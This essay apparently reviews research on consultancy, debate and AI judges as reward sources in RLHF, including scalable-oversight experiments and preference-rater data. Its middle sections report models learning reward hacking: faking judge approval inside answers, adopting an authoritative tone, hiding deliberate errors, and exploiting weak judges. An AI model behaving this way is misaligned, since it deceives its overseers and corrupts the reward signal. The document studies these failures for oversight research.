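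In the invented example with 90 ordinary and 10 treacherous questions, training led the consultant to give wrong answers where the judge was weakest. In this experiment, nobody had rewarded the consultant for fooling this judge, but its errors were still hard to catch. A mostly honest model may therefore make mistakes that raters accept even before RLHF has taught it anything about the raters.

Kenton and colleagues cut consultancy and debate from three rounds to one and found no significant effect on accuracy. The ability to ask questions had seemed to give consultancy judges an advantage over raters, but a longer exchange gave little protection, at least for model judges on these tasks.

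### Open consultancy as a way to label answers

Kenton and colleagues gave the consultant two options, whereas a model in RLHF writes its own answer. The experiments in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* are closer to RLHF. A stronger model solves a problem and then defends its solution in two speeches, and a weaker model labels the solution correct or incorrect. Nobody tells the stronger model to defend a wrong answer, so any wrong answer it gives is its own mistake.

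The researchers used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids and must work out the rule that links each pair, then apply it to a new grid. A program is correct if it passes hidden tests, and a puzzle answer must match the hidden grid exactly. The judge could see both the problem and the proposed solution, so only its own ability limited how well it could check the answer.

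| Task | Model that answers | Judge | Solved alone by the first | Solved alone by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% | 65% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% | 52% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% | 59% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 13% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 29% |

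In open consultancy, the judges erred mostly by accepting wrong answers. These cases made up 96% of errors for the Gemini judge, 92% for Opus, 82% for the larger Qwen judge, 75% for gpt-oss and 56% for the smallest Qwen judge. The imbalance is greater than it appears from these percentages, because most of the answers were correct, which gave the judges more chances to reject a right answer than to accept a wrong one.

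The researchers call this over-endorsement and argue that it is the worse kind of error for training. Accepting a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is rewarded, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

To see how much of this came from the argument, they also had judges label the same solutions without speeches, which they consider the closest match to an ordinary AI judge used as a reward model. Dividing the error rates by the shares of correct and incorrect solutions gives approximate acceptance rates, shown here for three of the pairs.

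| Judge | Correct answers accepted: answer alone | Correct answers accepted: with defense | Wrong answers accepted: answer alone | Wrong answers accepted: with defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 65% | 96% | 41% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5-35B (programming) | 94% | 95% | 65% | 61% |
| gpt-oss-20B (programming) | 95% | 93% | 40% | 42% |

On the puzzles, the Opus judge accepted about 30 percentage points more of the correct answers and about 30 points more of the wrong ones when given the defense. The Gemini judge also accepted more of both. Its wrong rejections fell from 10.8% to 0.8% of all answers, and its wrong acceptances rose from 13.3% to 18.3%.

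The Opus judge's accuracy still rose from 63% to 70%, because about 60% of the answers were correct. If half the answers had been wrong and the acceptance rates had stayed the same, its accuracy would have been about 62% without the defense and 63% with it. The same change in a judge's behavior can therefore improve accuracy when the expert is usually right but barely change it when a coin flip decides which side the expert argues.

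On the programming problems, the judges accepted many wrong answers even without a defense. For the larger Qwen model, adding a defense changed 115 of 988 verdicts, almost equally in each direction. Over-endorsement on these problems came mainly from the difficulty of spotting a bug in a plausible program, which would presumably also affect a judge that reads only finished answers.

### How the judges went wrong

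In one puzzle, Claude Opus 4.6 claimed that the output consisted of four quarters, two of them copies of the input and two mirror images of it. The judge accepted this and checked cells that the consultant had already checked. One of the puzzle's examples shows that the bottom-right quarter should not be a copy, but the judge never tried the rule on that example. The proposed grid was wrong in 165 cells.

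The researchers had another Claude Opus model read the judges' verdicts and classify their reasoning. In 89% to 100% of the wrong acceptances on puzzles, depending on the models and format, the judge had adopted the proposed rule and tested the answer against it instead of against the problem. On programming problems, the two weaker judges mostly repeated claims from the transcript without checking them. No person has verified this classification, so the exact percentages are less trustworthy than the broad pattern.

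The judges that adopted a false rule often did a lot of checking, but the expert had influenced what they checked. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal argue in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the same experiments, that an outside critic helps by giving the judge a specific claim to test, such as an input on which the program fails. On three of the five pairs, adding a critic reduced wrong acceptances by 7 to 10 percentage points of all answers. On the other two, it made little difference to the judge's performance, partly because the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers.

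### Whether the test still needs a liar

Commenters on the post argued about what open consultancy leaves out. The researchers had chosen it as their main baseline because forcing a model to defend an answer it rejects can make consultancy look artificially weak. They also let the critic agree with the proposed answer, so that both models could succeed together.

Michael objected that this was closer to a grader with some added components than to an adversarial debate. He granted that open consultancy is in some ways a more realistic baseline, but thought research on scalable oversight should test the adversarial case. A protocol that works when everyone is trying to get the answer right may fail when one model is trying to deceive the judge.

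He also questioned the researchers' use of macro-F1, which averages a judge's performance on correct and incorrect answers. A judge that guesses at random gets a higher macro-F1 if it says yes and no equally often, so the measure could favor debate over consultancy merely because consultancy judges say yes more often. But this doesn't explain the results, because plain error rates also fell when the researchers added a critic, from 19% to 8% for Gemini, from 30% to 19% for Opus and from 20% to 12% for the larger Qwen judge.

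The researchers acknowledged that their debates were not adversarial and said they planned to train models in both cooperative and competitive versions. There is still disagreement about which experiment without training is the better guide to RLHF. Open consultancy reproduces the mix of right and wrong answers a model would give, and shows which of its honest mistakes a judge would reward. Assigned consultancy measures how often a judge would accept a deliberate falsehood, including on questions the model could answer correctly.

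The better test for an RLHF policy may depend on the stage of training. At the start, the policy's errors are mostly honest mistakes, and open consultancy is the better match. If training then teaches it to give wrong answers because they score well, some of its errors will be ones it could have avoided. Open consultancy with an untrained model contains no errors of that kind, while assigned consultancy contains them but distributes them at random rather than where they would succeed.

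### Trusting an expert who is usually right

A judge's willingness to defer has very different effects in the two kinds of experiment. Suppose a judge would answer correctly a share s of the time alone, but adopts the consultant's answer in a share d of cases without assessing it. If the consultant is right a share q of the time, then

judge's accuracy = (1 − d)·s + d·q

When a coin flip assigns the consultant's answer, q is one half, so deferring to the consultant moves a judge's accuracy towards 50%, whether it started above or below that. A judge who was already at 50% stays there.

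Carro and colleagues found results that fit this pattern. They assigned Claude Opus 4.5 a true or false claim about one of ten scientific and technological developments, such as quantum computers or 3D-printed organs. Non-expert human judges, recruited online, chose between the two claims before and after the consultancy. Their accuracy was 51.25% before and 48.75% after, a difference that chance could easily explain, but their confidence rose.

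Judges who start near 50% accuracy will finish near 50% whether they ignore a consultant whose answer is assigned by coin flip or believe everything it tells them, so average accuracy doesn't show how much the consultant influenced them. The increase in confidence suggests that the arguments had some effect.

The effect is easier to see in AI judges, which started further from 50%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 84.38% to 76.56% after consultancy. When the researchers instructed it to begin with a true belief about the general topic, its accuracy on the specific claims fell from 92% to 75%. When they instructed it to begin with a false belief, its accuracy rose from 11% to 21%. Under the formula above, a judge would show the first drop if it blindly adopted the consultant's answer in 23% of cases, the second drop if it did so in 40%, and the rise if it did so in 26%.

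Kenton and colleagues found a similar result on the questions with images, where the judge and the consultant were the same model. The judge was significantly less accurate after hearing a consultant with an assigned side than when it answered alone.

If the consultant were right 90% of the time, the same deference would help. With 23% deference, Claude Sonnet 4's score would rise from 77% to nearly 86%, and a person's would rise from 51% to 60%. An experiment with assigned sides thus penalizes deference that would be sensible with an expert who is usually right.

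That good sense has a cost, because it can stop a judge from acting on its doubts. The judges in the experiments by Michael and colleagues accepted about 88% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. Suppose such a judge remains unconvinced by an argument. The probability that the expert is right all the same is

P(right | unconvinced) = 0.12·q / ( 0.12·q + 0.60·(1 − q) )

If a coin flip picked the side, an answer that leaves the judge unconvinced has a 17% chance of being right, and the judge should reject it. If the expert is right 90% of the time, that chance is 64%, and the judge should accept the answer despite being unconvinced. With these acceptance rates, a judge who wants to be right as often as possible should accept every answer once the expert is right more than about 83% of the time, and will then catch none of the expert's errors. The judge's verdicts then carry no information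 about which answers are wrong, even though the arguments still do.

This may be acceptable to anyone who wants an answer, but it is useless as a source of reward. Roger therefore wanted judges to score each argument as if its side had been assigned by a coin flip.

Recchia and colleagues tested people who knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. In one study, showing them arguments for both answers made them more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong, but not more accurate overall. In another, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching the questions online, even when those answers were wrong. The researchers argue that any oversight method should at least do better than simply deferring to the model, a test that random assignment makes too easy.

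Telling judges to be skeptical may not be enough either. The original instructions in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* warned the judge that the model defending its own answer was biased, and told it to verify the answer independently. When the researchers removed these and some related instructions, the larger Qwen judge's macro-F1 in consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.77. Elasky and colleagues explain that the skeptical instructions had made the judge reject many more correct answers without accepting correspondingly fewer wrong ones. It sometimes invented bugs in working programs. The gpt-oss judge did no better without the instructions, so the effect depends on the model. Replacing the Qwen judge with the larger model that had written the answers, while keeping the skeptical instructions, raised macro-F1 to 0.81.

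## Experiments that train the advocate to convince a judge

Roger asked whether a consultant trained to convince, and free to pick its side, would argue for what it thought was true or for whatever was easier to argue. Answering this requires experiments that reward the consultant for being believed, and several groups have since trained models on a judge's verdicts. In the largest experiment that let the model choose its answer, the model's accuracy rose at first and later fell.

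### Training a consultant on an assigned side

Arnesen and colleagues trained a consultant that could not choose its side, keeping the coin flip and the hidden stories. They first trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model, to imitate human and GPT-4 debaters, and used it as the consultant. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they fine-tuned on people's verdicts because the original model sided with the consultant 72% of the time.

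The consultant then wrote pairs of speeches, and the researchers estimated how confident the judge would end up in the consultant's side after each one. They used this confidence as the reward, r, and trained the consultant to favor the better speech with probability

P(favor speech 1) = σ( 10·r₁ − 10·r₂ )

If one speech left the judge 60% confident and the other 50%, the target was about 73%. Both speeches in a pair defended the same answer to the same question, so training could teach the consultant how to argue but not which answer to argue for.

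The consultant became more persuasive. The judge sided with it in 36% of sessions before this training and about 50% afterwards. The judge's accuracy on 433 test questions did not improve, although similar training for debate raised accuracy by four percentage points.

The consultant's win rate is the average of the judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers, while accuracy depends on the gap between them. Accuracy averaged 68% over the course of training. If it stayed at that level throughout, the acceptance rates must have been roughly these:

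| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on the judge's verdicts | 54% | 18% |
| After training | 68% | 32% |

On this estimate, the judge came to accept nearly twice as many falsehoods.

After training, the consultant quoted the story about 70% less, though this change was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech had already appeared in its first. Trained debaters quoted 96% more than before. The correlation between win rates with the original judge and with a different judge was 0.98 for debaters, compared with 0.51 for consultants. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that the consultant had learned what happened to convince one particular judge. Such tricks can work equally well for true and false answers.

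### Showing the judge a case for each answer

Arnesen and colleagues also tested two variants that bring consultancy closer to the comparisons raters make. In *ensembled consultancy*, the judge reads a case for each answer in separate sessions, and the researchers average the judge's probabilities. In *double consultancy*, the judge reads both cases together, but neither consultant has seen the other's. The researchers changed only the evaluation and used the consultant they had already trained to win single sessions.

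| Protocol | Judge's accuracy, averaged over training |
|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% |
| Double consultancy | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Most of debate's advantage over single consultancy therefore came from showing the judge a case for each side, and little from rebuttal. But judges in double consultancy did not become more accurate as the consultant became more persuasive.

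The ensembled result also bears on Roger's argument that a free consultant will tell the truth wherever the truth is easier to argue for. With c_true and c_false as the judge's confidence in each answer after hearing the case for it, the averaged probability of the correct answer is

½ · ( c_true + 1 − c_false )

This is above one half exactly when c_true exceeds c_false. An accuracy of 72% therefore means the true answer had the more convincing case on about 72% of the questions. A consultant that could choose its side and knew its judge perfectly would have done better by lying on the other 28%. Random variation between sessions pulls the 72% estimate towards 50%, so the real share of questions that favored the truth was probably somewhat higher.

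Double consultancy still differs from a rater's comparison because it guarantees that one case is for the right answer and the other for the wrong one. Two responses from the same model may both be right or both be wrong.

### Training a model that chooses its own answer

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind paper, comes closest to the experiment Roger wanted. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. For each problem, it reasoned in private and then wrote a solution for the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that the researchers did not update. They instructed the judge to decide whether the final answer was correct and to ignore persuasive language. They sampled eight verdicts and used the share in the model's favor as the reward.

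Nobody told the model which answer to defend. The researchers used the true answers only to track how often the model was right, not to train it. The judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own, and the model's accuracy started slightly below that.

They compared this with a run that rewarded correct answers directly, and with debate, in which a second copy of the model criticized each solution before the judge decided.

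| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| The judge, reading the solution alone | 72.6% |
| The judge, after reading a critique as well | 74.7% |
| The true answers | 77.3% |

At its peak, the model trained on the judge's verdicts alone had improved more than half as much as the model trained on the true answers. This supports the first half of Roger's argument, because a model trained only to convince the judge became better at mathematics, as correct solutions were more convincing.

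After the peak, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Developers without the true answers would have seen only the rising reward and could not have known when to stop training. Only someone with the answers could have secured even the 72.6% accuracy, since the researchers found the peak by looking back over the run.

The judge's verdicts also became a worse guide to correctness. The researchers measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 when verdicts match the truth perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated to it. If a and b are the judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers, q is the share of answers that are correct, and A is the share of all answers that the judge accepts, then

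MCC = (a − b) · √( q(1 − q) / (A(1 − A)) )

The MCC fell steadily when the model trained alone, and remained stable for much longer in debate.

### What the model learned instead of mathematics

Later in training, the model relied on unjustified shortcuts, adopted an authoritative tone and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed. It also wrote passages posing as the judge or an opponent and approving its own work. About 90% of its solutions contained such passages by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

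In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a secretary's pile over the course of a day, and the secretary always types the top one. The task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters after lunch, given only that letter 8 was typed before lunch. The model's answer of 128 relied on the mistaken assumption that letter 9 would be the first one typed after lunch. Letter 9 might already have been typed, or might arrive after the secretary had worked through some of the pile. The judge repeated the model's steps, including this assumption, and accepted the answer.

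The researchers say they lack a detailed account of why such behavior takes over when it does, but some simple arithmetic shows how the incentive can shift. The average reward is

reward = q·a + (1 − q)·b

A model can raise its reward by getting more answers right, which increases q, or by making its wrong answers more convincing, which increases b. Raising q by one percentage point adds a − b points of reward, and raising b by one percentage point adds 1 − q points.

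Suppose that the model is right 70% of the time, and that the judge accepts 95% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. An extra point of accuracy then adds 0.55 points of reward, and an extra point of persuasiveness on wrong answers adds 0.30. If the judge comes to accept 80% of wrong answers, an extra point of accuracy adds only 0.15, while an extra point of persuasiveness still adds 0.30. The more often the model fools the judge, the less it gains from being correct, so a small lapse can grow. This invented example leaves out how hard each kind of improvement is to learn.

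That difficulty matters because a trick may be easier to reuse than a mathematical skill. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, the model that learned from true answers did much better on its training problems than on new ones. The gap in rewards was smaller for the model that learned from the judge. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, while mathematical skills are more specific. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found a related difference on factual questions, where a judge's one-off mistakes affected only single questions but its doubts about a whole category carried over to new questions.

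### Instructing the model to answer wrongly

When the Google DeepMind researchers instructed the model to give wrong answers, they told it to solve the problem correctly in its private reasoning, decide where to hide an error, and then present the result to the judge as sincere.

At first the model mostly followed the instruction, although it sometimes revealed what it was doing in its text for the judge. Training then gradually weakened the instruction's effect, and the model reached about the same peak accuracy as it had without the instruction. The researchers think solving a problem correctly was an easier way to win than hiding a mistake in the solution.

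In a version with a weakened judge, the model learned to ignore the instruction over about the first 20% of training. It then exploited the judge more slowly than a model never given the instruction. The researchers suggest that the first model's reward was already high by then, so it had less to gain from exploitation.

The model lost nothing by ignoring the instruction, because its reward depended only on convincing the judge. Roger had suggested a harder test, in which the consultant would also earn a small bonus for bad answers. If it still told the truth, that would show that the pull towards honesty was strong, and that the result wasn't just luck in how the model started out.

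### Weaker judges and paired solutions

A judge that cannot solve the problems itself must rely more on what the model tells it. To create such a judge, the researchers turned off its step-by-step reasoning and limited its replies to under 50 words. The model that trained alone exploited this judge sooner.

They also tried to make the judge harder to fool by showing it two solutions to the same problem and rewarding only the one it preferred. They hoped that seeing a correct solution would stop the judge from falling for an incorrect one. Instead, the model exploited the judge faster than when the judge scored one solution at a time, because the judge's preference depended on things other than correctness.

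This seems to conflict with the benefit of double consultancy, but the pairs were different. Suppose the model solves a problem with probability p. The chance that two independent attempts are both right or both wrong is

p² + (1 − p)²

In at least half of such pairs, the two solutions are both correct or both wrong, so a judge can't choose between them on correctness. A judge that scores solutions one at a time could give both the same reward, but one that must pick a winner ends up rewarding tone, length or apparent confidence, and the model learns from that.

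RLHF also trains on comparisons, so this result is evidence against the idea that comparing responses makes raters safer judges than consultancy experiments suggest. However, the experiment was preliminary and used an AI judge, and the researchers did not examine in detail what the model had learned.

Their other attempt to help the judge also failed. They made the model divide its solutions into short numbered steps that the judge could check one at a time. Accuracy peaked at a lower level and then fell faster. They speculate that the format diverted effort from the mathematics.

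### When accuracy never rises

The early improvement in accuracy is not guaranteed. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two much smaller models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school mathematics. The judges were again language models that stayed fixed during training. Each judge read a solution and, without reasoning first, answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether it was correct. The reward depended on the probabilities the judge gave to "yes" and "no".

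The table shows results on 200 held-out problems before and after 150 training steps, for judges from the Qwen2.5 family of models.

| Model in training | Source of the reward | Accuracy | Share of answers the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 1.5-billion judge | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| 0.5 billion | 3-billion judge | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| 0.5 billion | 7-billion judge | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |
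| 0.5 billion | True answers | 33% → 32% | |
| 1.5 billion | 1.5-billion judge | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% |
| 1.5 billion | 3-billion judge | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% |
| 1.5 billion | 7-billion judge | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |
| 1.5 billion | True answers | 61% → 65% | |

Across all 12 combinations of model and judge, average accuracy never rose by more than four percentage points at any point in training. In a larger test, the 1.5-billion model gained about five points when its reward was based on the true answers, so it was capable of more improvement than the judges' rewards produced. The 0.5-billion model made no clear gain with either kind of reward, so its lack of progress cannot be attributed to the judges, although the weaker judges do seem to have caused its decline.

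These accuracy figures are for each model's most likely answer. When Wang sampled answers at random, as in training, accuracy did rise early on. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's random answers became 23 points more accurate within 50 steps, but its most likely answers improved by only 3.5 points, which could easily be chance. Training had mostly made the model give its usual answer more consistently. Some of the early gains in other experiments might also come from more consistent answers, if the researchers measured accuracy on random samples.

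The wrong solutions that fooled these judges were mostly fluent and ordinary. In one, the model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but added these up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer. The models did not need elaborate tricks, so a judge that overlooks mistakes may be enough to stop training from improving accuracy.

One likely reason for the contrast with the Gemini experiment is that Gemini's judge reasoned at length before deciding. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar effect on tasks without checkable answers. Models trained by judges that did not reason exploited them severely, while those trained by reasoning judges kept improving according to a stronger judge as well. But that stronger judge was also a language model, and Wang notes that the improvement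 came partly from adversarial outputs, so the higher scores don't show that the answers were better.

### The judge's skill and its lead over the model

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes exploitation as worst when the judge is weaker than the model it oversees. This could be because the judge is less capable than the model, or because a weaker judge makes more mistakes whatever it is judging. Wang tried to distinguish between these explanations by pairing models and judges of different sizes.

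In one planned comparison, a 3-billion-parameter judge had a large lead over a 0.5-billion-parameter model, and a 7-billion-parameter judge had a smaller lead over a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Training fooled the 3-billion judge about three times sooner, though it should have held out at least as long if a larger lead protected judges. Across the 12 combinations, judges that were initially better at telling right answers from wrong ones were fooled less deeply, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The correlation with the size of the judge's lead was −0.30 and could be due to chance.

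The judges' acceptance rates may explain this. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it initially accepted 80% of the correct answers. At first, the 1.5-billion-parameter judge accepted 45% of the 0.5-billion-parameter model's wrong answers, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 16%. The gap between the two rates, which determines how much extra reward a correct answer earns, was 35 percentage points for the weaker judge and 64 for the stronger one. By late in training, the weaker judge accepted 99% of wrong answers and the stronger one accepted 47%.

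Twelve combinations are too few to rule out an effect of the judge's lead over the model it judged, and only one of the judges was smaller than that model. Size also doesn't guarantee skill, since some judges with seven or eight billion parameters were fooled more than twice as much as others in that range.

### Selecting answers instead of training

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied the question with less compute in 2026 by using best-of-N, which samples several answers and keeps the one that the judge scores highest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 problems, and a smaller open model, Qwen3.6-35B, scored them. The researchers chose problems that Sonnet could sometimes, but not usually, solve.

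If the solutions are ranked from 1 (worst) to N (best) by the judge's score, best-of-n selects the one with rank k with probability

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that none of the n draws ranks above k, and the second is the chance that all of them rank below it. With 50 solutions and ten draws, the selected solution has a 65% chance of being one of the judge's five favorites, compared with 10% for a random pick.

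Whether accuracy rises or falls therefore depends on which solutions the judge ranks highest. It rises from 10% to 65% if the only five correct solutions are at the top, and falls from 90% to 35% if the only five wrong ones are. Arcadia Alignment found that stronger selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, but lowered it on programming problems and on formal proofs in the language Lean, even as the judge's approval rose.

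Judges in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* accepted many wrong answers to similar puzzles, but the number accepted does not affect selection, which depends only on how the judge ranks the answers.

Best-of-N is harsher than training in one way, because it picks a solution using the judge's actual score for every candidate. Roger had pointed out that this resembles giving the consultant a perfect model of its judge, and removes the honesty that can come from not knowing the judge's weaknesses. But best-of-N can select only from solutions the model already writes, whereas training can teach the model a new trick that it reuses across problems, as when the Gemini model learned to pose as its judge. The falls in accuracy on programming and proofs therefore show that these judges already overrated some wrong solutions before any model had learned to exploit them.

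### How long the pull towards truth lasts

A concurrent experiment, which *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares with its own, had a better result. Researchers trained Qwen3-30B on MATH, an easier set of competition problems, and its accuracy rose in every run, including one where it trained alone on the verdicts of a much weaker judge. The model could already solve nearly all of these problems, and the Google DeepMind researchers think this is why the other group limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (short pieces of text). Much of what the model had to learn was therefore probably easy for it. The published curves also come from a single random seed, and accuracy might still have fallen with longer training.

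In that experiment's debates, the critic learned to condemn almost every solution in emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers, but the solver's accuracy still rose. Arcadia Alignment explains that the model can improve without the judge's verdicts becoming more accurate, as long as they are informative on average. Correct answers can score badly under a harsh critic and still score better than wrong ones.

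The answer to Roger's question therefore depends on whether the model can earn reward more easily by solving problems correctly or by fooling the judge. Free choice favored the truth while the Gemini model could still readily learn to solve more problems and its judge caught enough mistakes to make that worthwhile. This effect weakened once the model had found ways to win without being right. For Wang's small models, fooling the judge was easier almost from the start. Assigned consultancy could not have revealed this pattern, because its consultant could not switch from a false answer to a true one.

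All these judges were language models that stayed fixed during training, and almost all the tasks had answers that researchers could check. A person would probably notice a solution containing text written as if by the judge, so the Gemini model's most common trick may be less of a danger with human raters. But Gemini's judge could solve two thirds of the problems unaided, and raters who can't do the task themselves would give correct answers less of an advantage. The judges were also instructed to assess only whether an answer was correct, whereas a reward model in RLHF learns from people's preferences, which may depend on many other things.

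## What raters are asked to judge

People who rate outputs for RLHF often see requests, such as those for stories or emails, that have no single correct answer. If falsehoods can win on only a few rated prompts, experiments in fooling a judge may matter little for RLHF. That depends on what the preference data contain, how raters choose, and whether training averages over the cases where falsehoods win or leads the model to find them.

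### Three meanings of "adversarial"

Researchers describe both consultancy and some preference data as adversarial, but the word covers three different situations.

In red-teaming, a user tries to provoke bad output. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) instructed people to "make the AI behave badly", for instance by getting it to say offensive things. The user is the attacker and can usually recognize a harmful reply, so the attack can succeed without the model fooling anyone.

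A question can also be adversarial because someone selected it for its tempting false answer. Michael and colleagues did this by keeping questions that hurried annotators got wrong. An honest expert can mislead a judge on such a question by making the same mistake.

Finally, a policy can work against its rater by giving whatever answer wins approval, even if it is false. Experimenters build this conflict into consultancy, but in RLHF it could appear on any prompt, including a friendly request for advice.

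RLHF resembles consultancy to the extent that it combines tempting questions with a policy that exploits them. Red-team prompts need not involve either, so a dataset full of them may have little in common with consultancy. Tempting questions can also be common in a dataset that has no red-team prompts.

### What the prompts ask for

Ouyang and colleagues had contractors sort the prompts behind InstructGPT's reward model by use.

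| Use | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Generating text | 45.6% |
| Open question answering | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% |
| Summarization | 4.2% |
| Classification | 3.5% |
| Answering questions about a supplied text | 2.6% |
| Extracting information | 1.9% |
| Other | 3.5% |

Question answering and classification, the uses closest to consultancy, made up about 18% of the prompts. Summarization and extraction, where a response can contradict its source, bring the total to about 25%. Many of the other prompts, such as a request for a story about a bear at the beach, have no true answer. But a request for an article about a real event also counts as text generation, so 18% is probably too low.

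In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues had crowdworkers write their own messages to Anthropic's models and choose between two replies at each turn. In red-team conversations, the crowdworkers chose the more harmful reply.

| Where the replies came from | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-team comparisons |
|---|---|---|
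| A model not yet trained on preferences | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| A reward model's favorite among several samples, usually 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models already trained with RLHF | 22,000 | 0 |

Red-team comparisons made up 27% of the total, but the source of the replies matters more to how closely raters resemble consultancy judges. About 47% of the comparisons came from the second and third batches, in which developers had selected replies or trained models to score highly on a reward model. Raters in those batches were closer to a consultancy judge's position than most InstructGPT raters were, even though hardly anyone was red-teaming by then.

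Newer datasets contain more technical work. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA collected ratings on 40,476 tasks drawn from real chatbot conversations. Programming made up 21.9% of the tasks, STEM 12.2%, non-English tasks 19.9%, and general requests 46.0%. The researchers told raters to skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, and questions that required knowledge of events after July 2024. The dataset therefore leaves out several subjects where a convincing falsehood could do serious harm, and a reward model trained on it alone would have to extrapolate to them.

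In other datasets, the rater is also the user. LMArena (2025) released 140,000 conversations from its public comparison site, from April to July that year. Voters judge two replies to a prompt they wrote themselves, and can declare a tie or reject both (Stanford AIMS Lab, *Arena 140K*). In an earlier count, coding accounted for 19% of 1.5 million votes (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*).

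Coding is much rarer in everyday use, at 4.2% of messages according to Harvard D3's summary of the 2025 study *How People Use ChatGPT*. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, users seek information or advice in 49% of messages and ask the model to carry out a task in 40%, while the other 11% are expressive.

These categories don't show directly whether a fact is at issue. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) provide a closer measure in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They sampled up to 50,000 examples each from Chatbot Arena, Bai and colleagues' HH-RLHF data, and Community Alignment, a dataset with raters in five countries. They kept the examples in which the user makes a claim about the world, a moral question, or their own work or character. This left 12,759, 18,060 and 10,964 examples, or at least 26%,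 36% and 22% of the samples.

Their filter misses questions in which the user claims nothing but the answer can be false. It also includes claims that nobody could check. Based on all these figures, a fact is plausibly at issue in a fifth to a half of rated prompts.

### How the instructions rank truth

Raters have to weigh truth against other qualities that make a response good, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. When these conflicted, Ouyang and colleagues had raters put helpfulness first in the data used to train the reward model, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation of the finished models.

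Bai and colleagues told raters that "lying isn't helpful", but largely let them decide what helpfulness meant. The researchers didn't expect raters to do much fact-checking, and found that raters often preferred responses with links that didn't work. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced Community Alignment, asked its 3,603 raters for their "genuine opinions", an instruction better suited to studying values than to checking facts.

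The HelpSteer3 guidelines are much stricter. Overall helpfulness comes first, followed by correctness and completeness, then clarity. Raters should call a response "much better" if it is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake. They should also consider how much each mistake matters. In the guidelines' example, about who won the 2024 European football championship, a response that correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong beats one that names England with the right date and city.

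Raters also wrote short justifications for their choices. Wang and colleagues found words related to correctness or completeness in 49.4% of these justifications, words related to clarity in 49.5%, and words related to length in 31.2%. In science and mathematics, the figure for correctness was 62.4%.

HelpSteer3 raters could use a search engine but not AI tools. Search access gave them an advantage over consultancy judges, who couldn't read the story. But raters usually compare finished responses from one or two models, and such comparisons made the judge easier to exploit in the Gemini experiment with paired solutions. HH-RLHF raters could ask follow-up questions, but only after picking a reply.

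Raters are not scored on whether they are right, either. Developers often compare their ratings with each other, which can penalize a careful rater. Wang and colleagues collected three to five ratings for each pair, kept the three that agreed most, and discarded pairs on which even those three differed widely. If four raters miss an error and the fifth catches it, this procedure treats the fifth rating as an outlier.

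### How often raters agree

The contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and those in a separate group agreed 77.3%. Bai and colleagues found about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. In *TaP* (2025), three doctoral students who judged pairs of responses to 300 prompts agreed nearly 80% of the time.

If each rater picks the better response with probability a, and raters err independently, two of them agree with probability

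a² + (1 − a)²

If every comparison had a right answer and raters erred independently, 72.6% agreement would imply that each rater is right about 84% of the time, and 63% agreement would imply about 76%. But some disagreements reflect taste, and raters sometimes make the same mistake. A convincing falsehood could fool all of them, so they might agree most on the comparisons they judge worst.

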